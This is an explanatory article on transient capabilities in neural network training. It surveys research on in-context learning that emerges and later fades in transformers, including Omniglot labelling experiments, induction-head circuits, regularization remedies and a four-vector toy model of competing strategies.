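# Capabilities that appear and then fade while a neural network trains

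## What does it mean for an ability to appear and then fade during training?

A neural network can gain an ability partway through training and lose it before training ends, even when the data hasn't changed and the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) keeps falling. Such an ability is called a transient capability. Researchers have found examples in small networks that label images, networks that solve regression problems, image generators, and language models with billions of parameters.

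### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula compares its outputs with the right answers to compute a score called the training loss, and an optimization algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved that score. In the cases discussed here, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Held-out loss is the same quantity on examples that the network never trained on.

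A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers need checkpoints to study transient capabilities after training, and much of the evidence on language models comes from a few projects that published theirs. One is Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. *Pythia* (2023) reports 154 checkpoints per model, most of them 1,000 steps apart, with each step covering about 2.1 million tokens (words and word fragments). These checkpoints come from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text.

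Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from some positions in the input to others. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit more strictly as the smallest part of the model that is faithful to its behaviour on a task, meaning that the behaviour stays the same when everything outside that part is corrupted.

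The best-known circuit of this kind is the induction head. If "Anna Petrov" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Anna", an induction head finds the earlier "Anna" and raises the probability of the token that followed it, "Petrov". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as two attention heads in different layers. The first marks each token with information about the token before it, and the second uses those marks to find the token to copy. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

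Induction heads are one way to do in-context learning (ICL), which means using examples in the input to solve a task with no change to the weights. Its counterpart is in-weights learning (IWL), answering from associations that training has stored in the weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, contrast the two by speed: a few examples suffice for the first, while the second builds up slowly over many weight updates. (Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any drop in loss between early and late tokens of a text.)

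The distinction between generalizing and memorizing solutions is separate from the one between ICL and IWL. A generalizing solution also works on tasks or data outside the training set, while a memorizing solution is specialized to the training tasks or examples. In many experiments ICL is the generalizing solution and IWL the memorizing one, but knowledge stored in the weights can also generalize, as when a model applies a rule of grammar to sentences it has never seen.

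### How the loss can fall while an ability disappears

In an invented example, a small transformer reads lines such as "Dan tea, Eve milk, Eve" and must supply the next word, which is always "tea" or "milk". In the training data, Dan always goes with tea and Eve with milk, so either of two rules solves every line. The copying rule finds the earlier mention of the name and repeats the word after it. The recall rule uses the stored fact that Eve goes with milk instead of the list.

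Telling the rules apart requires an evaluator, or probe, which is a test set built so that different strategies give different answers. Swapping the drinks is enough here. After "Dan milk, Eve tea, Eve", the copying rule gives "tea" and the recall rule gives "milk".

Let *a* be the strength with which the copying rule pushes the output towards its answer, and *b* the strength of the recall rule, both in log-odds. On a training line the two pushes add up, so the right answer gets probability 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)) and the loss is ln(1 + e^−(a+b)). On a swapped line they oppose each other, and the copied answer gets probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Three checkpoints might then look like this (all numbers invented):

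| Step | Copying strength *a* | Recall strength *b* | Training loss | Probability of the copied answer on the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |

The loss depends only on the sum of the two rules' strengths, while the probe result depends only on their difference. Between the second and third checkpoints, the loss falls twelvefold while the ability to read a drink off the list almost disappears. Testing on new lines generated the same way wouldn't reveal this either, because both rules give the right answer on those lines too.

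The probe score would have dropped even if the copying rule had not weakened. If *a* had stayed at 3 while *b* rose to 5, the score would have been 0.12. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the network has lost the first rule or whether a stronger one now outweighs it. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training should come to favour recall, since strengthening either rule lowers the loss.

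Researchers have long observed that several rules can fit the same data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels, or location, since each kind of object always appeared in the same two corners. It did well on new pictures of the same sort, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects' positions changed, because it had learned to use location. Only out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution than the training data, revealed this.

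When a capability is transient, the rule the network uses changes over time. This change can be gradual. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks a small transformer in which two strategies coexist from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the network shifts from one to the other.

Competing rules seldom agree on every example in real text, and they don't have to for an ability to fade. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models on web text and tracked the rule that "she" should follow a girl's name. This rule competed with a general preference for "he", which was more common in the corpus. The two conflict whenever "she" follows a girl's name, so losing the first rule makes predictions worse, but an average over all tokens can hide the change. If a rule matters for one token in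 10,000 and losing it lowers the log-probability of that token by 3, the average loss rises by 0.0003, which is far too little to see on a curve that is falling for many other reasons.

Li and Sreedhar also used a control that the invented example lacks. Their conflict probe has prompts like "Sue cried because", where the rule and the preference disagree. The control has prompts like "Tom cried because", where both lead to "he". A model that fails the conflict probe but passes the control can still handle the construction and has stopped applying the rule. If it failed both, a general breakdown would be the more likely explanation.

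### Four paths through training

In the simplest case, an ability improves and then declines. In one of Li and Sreedhar's runs, accuracy on the conflict probe reached 0.94 by step 925 and was close to zero by step 3,500, though the model trained on the same stream of text throughout. Individual components of a network can also strengthen and then weaken. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) scores how strongly the best induction head in each Pythia model attends to the token that the repeated pattern predicts. In the 70-million-parameter model, the score jumped to 0.93 early in training and had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

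In a different pattern, dip and recovery, accuracy falls before it rises, so a checkpoint taken during the dip can look like failure. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They scored the answer as a choice between the two names, so guessing earns one half. The 160-million-parameter model started near that level, sank to 32 percent at step 2,000 and later climbed to almost perfect accuracy. Its loss on a fixed sample from its training corpus fell throughout the dip, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine more runs, with a different random seed, data order or starting weights, all dipped below chance too. Accuracy fell so far below one half because the model was temporarily applying a wrong rule, which was to repeat the name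 that occurred twice.

Some abilities appear and disappear repeatedly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo3-32B simple sums, preceded by worked examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3. The correct answer to the next sum was 8, but a model that continued the count would answer 4. The model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

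The mechanism behind an ability can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed the heads that Pythia-160M uses on the Mary-and-John task. One head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. When heads dropped out, others replaced them, the steps of the overall algorithm stayed the same, and performance held steady. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a related case on the same kind of task, in which the smallest set of heads that carries the relevant information grew from two to three and shrank back over the second half of training, with accuracy unchanged. No ability fades in these cases, but anyone who tracked only the one head in Pythia-160M would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the skill.

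The path an observer sees depends partly on how often checkpoints are saved. With only the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens, OLMo3-32B would look steady on those sums. The model would seem never to have learned the pronoun rule if the only checkpoints were from steps 0 and 3,500.

### Catastrophic forgetting, overfitting and grokking

Networks also lose abilities through the more familiar process of catastrophic forgetting, the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the first demonstrations to 1989 and 1990, when experiments on simple networks overturned an earlier guess that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. Forgetting happens because the data changes. When a network trains on one task and then only on a second, its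 weights shift to suit the second. If the two tasks are mixed, the same network learns both. A transient capability fades even though the training data stays the same, so mixing in old data is not a remedy.

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new examples from the same distribution. The held-out loss starts to rise, and the standard defence is to stop training at that point. In the tea-and-milk example, the held-out loss never starts to rise. Overfitting and the fading of an ability do overlap when the strategy that prevails is to store individual training examples, which doesn't help with new ones.

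In grokking, the order is reversed, and the network memorizes first and generalizes later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It answered the training equations almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. In between, held-out loss rose for a long time before it fell. One explanation for the switch from memorizing to generalizing, given by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, is that the generalizing circuit gets the same output from smaller weights.

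Varma and colleagues also predicted and then produced the reverse of grokking, which they named ungrokking. When a network that has already grokked is trained further on a much smaller dataset, it goes back to memorizing. They class this as a special case of catastrophic forgetting because someone has to change the dataset. Li and Sreedhar used the name "natural ungrokking" for what happened to their pronoun rule because the effect is similar, but their models fell back without any change in the training text.

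### Why researchers expected abilities to last

Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, so it is hard to see why further training would remove an ability that helped lower it. For a long time, measurements gave little reason to think this happened. Loss curves are smooth, and scores on common benchmarks mostly climb and then level off. Tigges and colleagues tracked four simple language tasks across 300 billion tokens and found that once a model began to learn a task, its performance generally did not decline. The one marked exception was the smallest model's performance on matching verbs to subjects.

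Research on how abilities arise also gave the impression that they last, because it focused on when they first appear. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form suddenly early in training, in language models of every size they examined with more than one layer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whatever the size of the model. That finding doesn't rule out a later decline, but it suggests that a model crosses the threshold only once.

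Chan and colleagues noted in 2022 that some of their transformers lost an initial bias towards in-context learning as training went on. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the name "persistence" for the assumption that an ability lasts once it is learned, and showed that this assumption fails in transformers trained to label images. They described the fading as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. They also pointed out that developers rely on persistence when they train small models, which are cheap to run, on far more data than is optimal for a fixed computing budget. Developers often do this, and judge the extra training worthwhile because the loss is still falling.

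## When does in-context learning fade in transformers trained to label images?

In 2022, Chan and colleagues asked which features of natural language lead a transformer to learn in context when its training isn't designed for that purpose. They trained networks on sequences of images and labels, changed one property of the data at a time, and stopped after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues took settings from that work that had strongly favoured in-context learning, trained for up to 50 million steps, and found that in-context learning faded.

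### A task with two solutions

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a number as its label. The network reads eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label it must predict. Labels stay the same throughout training, so the network can memorize them. It can also copy the answer from the sequence if the sequence is "bursty", meaning that three of the eight images belong to the query's class. (Natural text is bursty too, since a name that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon.) Another three images share a different class, so repeating the most common label doesn't work.

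Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning grew stronger with a larger share of bursty sequences, more classes, more variation among the images of a class, and several possible labels per class. These changes usually weakened in-weights learning. Both kinds of learning coexisted when class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank *x* occurs with probability proportional to *x*^−α. At α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the networks memorized the ten most common classes and could still label new characters from the context. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, never learned in context on the same data.

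Singh and colleagues' default network had 12 layers and trained only on bursty sequences, drawn from 1,600 classes of 20 images each. At 32 sequences per step, 50 million steps amount to 1.6 billion sequences, or about a million queries per class. The images can combine in about 10^27 ways, so a sequence almost never repeats, but each of the 32,000 images appears many times.

Two evaluators tracked in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) during training. The ICL evaluator showed four images from each of two classes and randomly relabeled the classes 0 and 1, so labels stored during training didn't help. Only the outputs for 0 and 1 counted, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. The IWL evaluator kept the training labels but left the query's class out of the context, so the network had to rely on a stored label. Chance accuracy on this test was 1 in 1,600.

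### Rise and decline

In-context accuracy rose, peaked some time after step 500,000, where the earlier runs had ended, and then slowly disappeared. Accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling. Both random seeds showed the same pattern.

The decline that Chan and colleagues had noted was easy to explain. It appeared when some training sequences were not bursty, and the context in those sequences doesn't contain the answer, so the network has to memorize. In the longer runs, every training sequence had the answer in its context, so the network could solve the task by copying and didn't need to store labels. Singh and colleagues suggested that copying might still leave a little loss to remove, because an attention head spreads its attention over several positions and never matches the query perfectly, whereas a stored label doesn't depend on such a match. They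 didn't test this idea.

In the tea-and-milk example, a low score could mean either that copying had weakened or that recall had become stronger than copying. The ICL evaluator helps distinguish these explanations because the stored label is normally not one of the two answers that count. Even a weak remaining tendency to copy should push the score above 50 percent, so the decline suggests that copying itself had weakened.

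A stricter test swaps the labels of two familiar classes, so that copying a label from the context and recalling it from memory give different answers. Singh and colleagues tried this in shorter runs with fixed image features. With 12,800 classes, made by rotating and flipping the characters, the score on the swapped labels clearly declined while the score on the standard ICL evaluator did not. With 1,600 classes, the score on the swapped labels never passed 50 percent.

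Accuracy on the IWL evaluator rises slowly because the evaluator removes the right label from the context, where it always appears during training. When the researchers put the right label back, next to the wrong image, accuracy began to rise sooner. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* later found that a hybrid strategy, which uses both stored labels and the context, replaces in-context learning.

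### What makes the decline faster or slower

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see whether the fading was specific to one setting. In every variation where in-context learning appeared, it later faded, though at very different speeds.

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More layers | No consistent effect on height or timing | About equally steep |
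| More classes | Higher | Gentler |
| More images per class (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 (uniform) | Much later | Gentle |
| Zipf exponent 2 | No in-context learning | None to observe |
| Inputs built from language-model tokens | Lower and earlier | Sooner |
| Larger embeddings (more numbers per input element) | Higher | Gentler |

In-context learning peaked higher and declined more gradually with 12,800 classes of 20 images each than with 1,600 classes of 160, although both datasets had 256,000 images. A network with more classes trains on each one less often, which may be why it takes longer to memorize them. With the number of classes fixed, increasing the images per class from 20 to 160 lowered the peak.

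As a step towards language, the researchers replaced the images with the vectors that four LLaMA language models use to represent tokens, grouping similar vectors into 3,200 classes of five. In-context learning was fragile on this data, and with one set of starting weights it never emerged. When it did emerge, it faded on all eight datasets that they built this way.

Larger embeddings might make in-context learning last longer by improving it directly, or by giving it and memorization more room. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only copying from the context could solve, and others on data that only memorizing could solve. Larger embeddings consistently helped the networks that had to memorize but not those that had to copy. The researchers concluded that in-context learning lasts longer with larger embeddings because it competes less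 with memorization for space.

### L2 regularization

The only change that seemed to stop the decline was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, so that training favours small weights. As Singh and colleagues raised the penalty, the decline shrank until it was no longer visible within the run, and in-weights learning rose and fell instead. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing 1,600 classes. When the penalty's coefficient went above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and the network didn't memorize the labels either.

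Penalizing only the attention layers didn't help. The decline slowed when the penalty applied to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research had located much of a transformer's stored knowledge in them. So the penalty seems to protect copying by making memorization harder. However, the training loss levels off at a higher value, and the network ends up with little or no in-weights learning. Stopping training at the right time was the only effective way Singh and colleagues knew to end up with both abilities in the same network.

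### Unfamiliar tokens and resetting the embeddings

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied a more demanding kind of in-context learning, in which a model has to use the context to handle a completely unfamiliar word, as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug". They tested this by replacing a token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, with random numbers. They call success on such tokens structural in-context learning.

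One study used the MultiBERTs, which are retrained copies of the language model BERT. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a small classifier to read a word's part of speech from the model's internal state. The classifier's accuracy on random embeddings spiked early in BERT's training and then fell to chance. The model's handling of familiar words also changed, but more slowly. In scrambled sentences such as "The happy is dog", later checkpoints increasingly encoded a word's usual part of speech, whatever its position.

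The same thing happened in Pythia-1.4B with syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". Accuracy spiked and then fell below chance when X was an untrained token, but it kept improving until it was almost perfect when all three symbols were ordinary letters. Testing only familiar symbols would therefore have missed the decline.

L2 regularization had preserved ordinary in-context learning, but it didn't preserve this kind. Anand and colleagues instead used active forgetting, a technique from work on adding new languages to a model. It replaces all the embeddings with fresh random ones at regular intervals, usually every 1,000 steps in their main experiments, so the network can't rely on what they store. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, this gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen tokens but prevented the models from memorizing anything in their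 embeddings. When the embeddings were reset only during an early phase of training and then allowed to train normally, the models memorized common words and used the context for rare and new ones.

A related method worked on an already pretrained model. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 large for another 2,000 steps, replacing the embeddings of about 10 percent of tokens with random ones and restoring the originals after each step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while accuracy on familiar ones fell only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.923.

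These results may describe a different process from the one in the image experiments. As ordinary training proceeds, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives form separate clusters, far from random vectors, so the later layers stop receiving inputs that resemble an unseen token. When Anand and colleagues repeated the labelling task with learned token embeddings instead of images, structural in-context learning vanished abruptly while in-context learning on familiar tokens persisted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because their tokens sometimes carried a different label from the usual one. The network couldn't solve that task by memorization alone, so it needed the context throughout training.

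### Replications and exceptions

Later experiments have reproduced the basic result. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reproduces it in a network with two attention layers and only two labelled images in the context. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same shift from using the context to using memory in an unrelated synthetic task with five classes and six labelled examples of each. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Omniglot for 40 million steps with four seeds, and saw in-context learning rise early and then gradually decline.

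Kapl and colleagues also found that looped networks, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times, kept more in-context learning and memorized less than an ordinary 12-layer network. Networks that started with four layers and grew to 12 by copying layers during training did too. But an ordinary four-layer network did about as well as the grown one, so growing may just preserve the behavior of a shallow network. This also suggests that depth matters more than the earlier experiments indicated.

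In other experiments, in-context learning lasted or appeared late under some conditions. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, gave each Omniglot character one of two labels and varied how often the labels in the context were correct. When the labels were fixed, the networks tended to start by copying from the context and shift towards memory. When the context was always correct, they still relied strongly on it at the end of training. Their in-context learning might have declined later, because those runs processed 6.4 million sequences, less than half of what the default network of Singh and colleagues had processed before its in-context accuracy peaked.

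Ku and colleagues also reversed the order by using 100 characters instead of 1,623. The networks then memorized labels first and used the context later, which the researchers explain by how quickly 100 labels can be memorized. The early memorization fits that explanation well. The later switch is harder to interpret, because each character's label in this experiment flipped about once every 2,000 steps on average. Memorized labels kept going out of date, which never happened in the runs where in-context learning faded.

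The most informative exception occurs when the context contains an exact copy of the query image. In the standard task, the matching images in the context are different drawings of the query's character. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, put the query image itself into the context of some training sequences. In-context learning became stronger and declined less, and one copy per sequence was enough to produce in-context learning. On three collections of photographs (CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and the texture dataset DTD), in-context learning appeared with exact copies but not with bursty sequences alone. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* also reports that in-context learning persists when the context and query images match. Both results would be expected if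 imperfect matching is the weakness of copying.

The results of Bratulić and colleagues seem to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that variation within a class helps in-context learning. The difference is probably due to how easy memorizing was in each experiment. In the 2022 experiment, the condition with the least variation gave each class a single image, which made both matching and memorizing easy. Bratulić and colleagues kept the full variety of images and copied only the query, so memorizing stayed hard.

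### How far the result reaches large language models

Singh and colleagues named the lack of experiments on large language models as perhaps their most significant limitation. They suggested that the effect might have gone unnoticed there because text has a huge number of "classes" with Zipf-like frequencies, and both properties delay the decline. Bratulić and colleagues add that text is full of exact repetitions of words and phrases, which may make in-context learning more stable. In the image experiments, more classes and a moderate skew only postponed the fading, so in-context learning could still fade in a language model that trains for long enough.

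Direct measurements on language models have so far shown in-context learning fading for unfamiliar tokens, as in Pythia-1.4B, but not for ordinary few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples. Kapl and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and tested them on 19 such tasks with ten examples each. In the 3-billion-parameter models, scores improved during training. Another common measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between roughly the 50th and the 500th token of a text, declined over the same period. This happened because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones, so it doesn't indicate that the models were losing the ability to learn from examples. These models trained on 100 billion tokens, about 33 per parameter, so the results don't cover the much longer training that Singh and colleagues warned about.

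## What changes inside the network when in-context learning fades?

Accuracy curves show that in-context learning declines, but not which parts of the network change. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reproduces the decline, which Singh and colleagues first demonstrated, in a transformer small enough to analyze part by part. In this network, in-context learning and the strategy that replaces it use the same second-layer attention heads. The replacement develops slowly and helps in-context learning form before displacing it, hence "coopetition", a game theory term for cooperation between competitors.

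### A hybrid strategy and four evaluators

The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Its input is two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image. One of the two labelled images always belongs to the query's class. Training uses 12,800 classes of rotated and flipped Omniglot characters, with 20 images and one permanent label per class.

The network can also learn a combination of in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL), which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It uses stored associations to choose between the labels in the context. The right label has to be in the context, but the image next to it doesn't matter.

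Four evaluators distinguish between these strategies. In the table below, characters A, B and C have the training labels 24, 37 and 41, and the query is always another drawing of A.

| Sequence | Context | Answer from ICL | Answer from CIWL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A 24, B 37 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL evaluator | A 0, B 1 | 0 | A guess |
| CIWL evaluator | B 24, C 41 | A guess | 24 |
| IWL evaluator | B 37, C 41 | Wrong | Wrong |
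| Flip evaluator | A 37, B 24 | 37 | 24 |

The IWL evaluator requires the network to recall the label 24 unaided, and chance accuracy is 1 in 12,800. The other three evaluators count only the two labels in the context as possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50 percent.

The Flip evaluator works like the swapped drinks in the tea-and-milk example. It treats the copied label as the correct answer, so pure ICL scores 1, pure CIWL scores 0, and a score of one half means the two are equally strong. It is used to measure which strategy determines the output when both are present, after the ICL and CIWL evaluators have tested for each one separately.

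The Flip score peaked early in training, when ICL dominated. It then fell below one half and reached zero after roughly 20 million sequences, while accuracy on the CIWL evaluator rose to almost 99 percent. Accuracy on the ICL evaluator also declined, so the ability to copy had itself weakened. Pure IWL hardly developed, and even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL evaluator was only 0.08 percent, compared with 0.008 percent for guessing.

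### How the final strategy works

At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query to the label that was paired with the query's class during training, and copy that label to the output. In the CIWL row of the table, they attend to 24 even though it is next to a drawing of B.

To check that this attention determines the answer, the researchers switched off all second-layer heads but one and set that head's attention by hand, giving a chosen share to the right label and the rest to the wrong one. Accuracy tracked the share on the right label almost perfectly. This held for every second-layer head, so each copies whichever label it attends to.

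The first layer affects the output almost entirely through the information it passes to the second layer. Cutting its direct connection to the output lowered accuracy on the CIWL evaluator only from 98.7 to 98.5 percent. An attention head computes a key and a value at each position. It compares the keys with a query, a vector from the current position, to determine where to attend, and then passes on the values from those positions. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered accuracy to 57.5 percent, and removing its contribution to the values lowered it to 59.3 percent. Removing its contribution to the queries lowered accuracy only to 95.4 percent.

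This dependence is odd because CIWL doesn't need two layers. A one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well, though it never developed ICL, since an induction circuit needs a head in each of two layers. The two-layer network's reliance on its first layer makes more sense given what the same heads were doing earlier in training.

### First-layer heads change their role

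While ICL dominates, the network uses an ordinary induction circuit. For example, the context might contain a drawing of A followed by the label 24, then a drawing of B followed by the label 37, with another drawing of A as the query. A first-layer head at the label 24 attends to the previous token, the drawing of A, and stores information about that drawing at the label's position. A second-layer head then attends to the position whose stored information resembles the query and copies the label 24.

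As ICL fades, the first-layer heads at each label's position stop attending to the previous token and attend to the label itself. The researchers believe that these heads now turn each label into a typical representation of its class, so that the position of 24 carries information about character A whatever image precedes it. They couldn't verify this directly, but it would explain how the second layer can work as before, attending to a position that resembles the query and copying the label there.

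Two experiments that combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run support this account. In one, the researchers replaced every checkpoint's second-layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Apart from an initial flat stretch, all the evaluator curves closely matched the originals, including the rise and fall of ICL. Second-layer weights from a network that relied on CIWL could therefore carry out ICL when combined with an earlier first layer.

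In the other experiment, they combined the embeddings and first-layer weights from one checkpoint with the remaining weights from later checkpoints. The network still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint, so the change from ICL to CIWL takes place in the first half of the network. These swaps can't distinguish the effect of the first-layer heads from that of the embeddings, but the measured attention patterns suggest that the heads are responsible.

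The researchers also identified three first-layer heads that attended to previous tokens at checkpoints near the peak of ICL. Switching them off at those checkpoints reduced accuracy on the ICL evaluator to chance. The second-layer induction heads, by contrast, remain after ICL has faded, so finding them at a late checkpoint doesn't show that the network still learns from its context.

### How the later strategy helps ICL form

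It is not obvious why ICL appears at all if training eventually favours CIWL. Perhaps CIWL can only develop by way of ICL. To test this, the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. ICL never appeared, yet CIWL developed on almost the same schedule. Ku and colleagues have proposed studying whether early ICL speeds up the learning of in-weights solutions, and in this network it made little difference.

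The researchers also tested whether the random starting weights happened to contain most of an ICL circuit already. They restarted training from the same weights with the three important first-layer heads switched off from the beginning. ICL still appeared, slightly later, and faded more slowly, so it didn't depend on those particular heads.

They favour the explanation that a network learning CIWL builds parts that ICL also needs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) had already shown why an induction circuit is hard to learn from scratch. They trained similar networks on data that only ICL could solve, because each sequence paired images and labels at random. The loss stayed for a while at ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from splitting the probability equally between the two labels in the context, and then fell suddenly.

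The delay arises because the circuit has three parts that are of little use separately. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the query to that information, and one copies the label to the output. When the researchers supplied any two working parts and held them fixed, the network learned the third smoothly. Matching took longer to learn when there were more classes, and copying took longer when there were more labels.

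With 12,800 classes and 12,800 labels, the network learned very slowly from data that only ICL could solve. On the standard data, which both strategies can solve, ICL had emerged by about 3 million sequences. So the network learned ICL faster when another strategy could also solve the task.

In the next test, the researchers trained on ICL-only data again but fixed the second-layer and output weights at their values from the end of a standard run. ICL now emerged quickly. However, ICL had been present earlier in the standard run and might have shaped those weights. The researchers therefore repeated the test with weights from a run on CIWL-only data, in which the right label always appeared next to the wrong image and ICL was useless.

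Weights from that run worked only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Before then, the second layer had presumably not learned enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialized, since nothing in its training data rewarded keeping it usable for ICL. In the standard run, ICL appears well before 10 million sequences, so CIWL-only training can't by itself explain how quickly ICL emerges. When ICL and CIWL are both useful, they may together improve the shared second layer faster than CIWL can alone.

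CIWL can also prevent ICL from appearing if it develops too early. When the researchers continued training early checkpoints from the CIWL-only run on the standard data, ICL rose and then faded as usual. ICL never appeared when they started from later checkpoints.

### A model with four vectors

To see whether sharing and competition are enough to produce this rise and fall, the researchers built a model with only four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each has a target value, marked with a star. Mechanism 1 stands for ICL and needs *a*, *b* and *c*. Mechanism 2 stands for CIWL and needs *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared vectors *b* and *c* represent the second layer, while *a* and *d* represent the two roles that the first layer can play. The errors of the two mechanisms are

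E₁ = ‖a⋆⊗b⋆⊗c⋆ − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d⋆⊗b⋆⊗c⋆ − d⊗b⊗c‖²

and gradient descent minimizes the loss

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of the resulting numbers. Because each mechanism is a product of three vectors, getting one vector right helps little while the others are wrong, which reproduces the long plateau before an induction circuit forms. The three-vector model in the 2024 study works the same way but contains only one mechanism.

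Because the two errors are multiplied, either mechanism could solve the task alone if the offset μ were zero. With a positive μ, the first factor is always at least μ, so the product reaches zero only when mechanism 2 is perfect. The offset therefore represents the small loss that remains when a network relies on ICL. The last term, with strength α, represents competition for the first layer and is zero only if *a* or *d* is zero. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when *b*, *c* and *d* are at their targets and *a* is zero.

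In the simulations, *a*, *b* and *c* had 20 entries each, *d* had 160, and μ and α were both 0.1. The researchers gave *d* more entries so that it would take longer to learn, just as CIWL takes longer to learn than ICL. Mechanism 1 was almost fully learned after about 5,000 steps, and then *a* returned to zero.

The gradients show why (leaving out constants that adjust for the size of the vectors):

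∂L/∂a = E₂ × ∂E₁/∂a + 2α‖d‖²a

∂L/∂d = (E₁ + μ) × ∂E₂/∂d + 2α‖a‖²d

Early on, E₂ is large, so *a* moves strongly towards its target, and it arrives first because it has few entries. E₁ is then close to zero, but the offset keeps *d* moving slowly towards its own target. As *d* improves, E₂ shrinks, which weakens the force holding *a* in place. At the same time, the competition term pushes *a* towards zero more strongly because *d* is larger. Once *a* starts to shrink, E₁ rises again and *d* learns faster, which speeds up the decline of *a*.

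A simplified case shows that the loss can fall throughout this exchange. Suppose *b* and *c* have already reached their targets and all target vectors have length 1. If *x* is the fraction of *a* that is in place and *y* is the fraction of *d* that is in place, the loss is ((1 − x)² + 0.1)(1 − y)² + 0.1x²y².

| Fraction of *a* in place | Fraction of *d* in place | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.100 |
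| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.044 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.032 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

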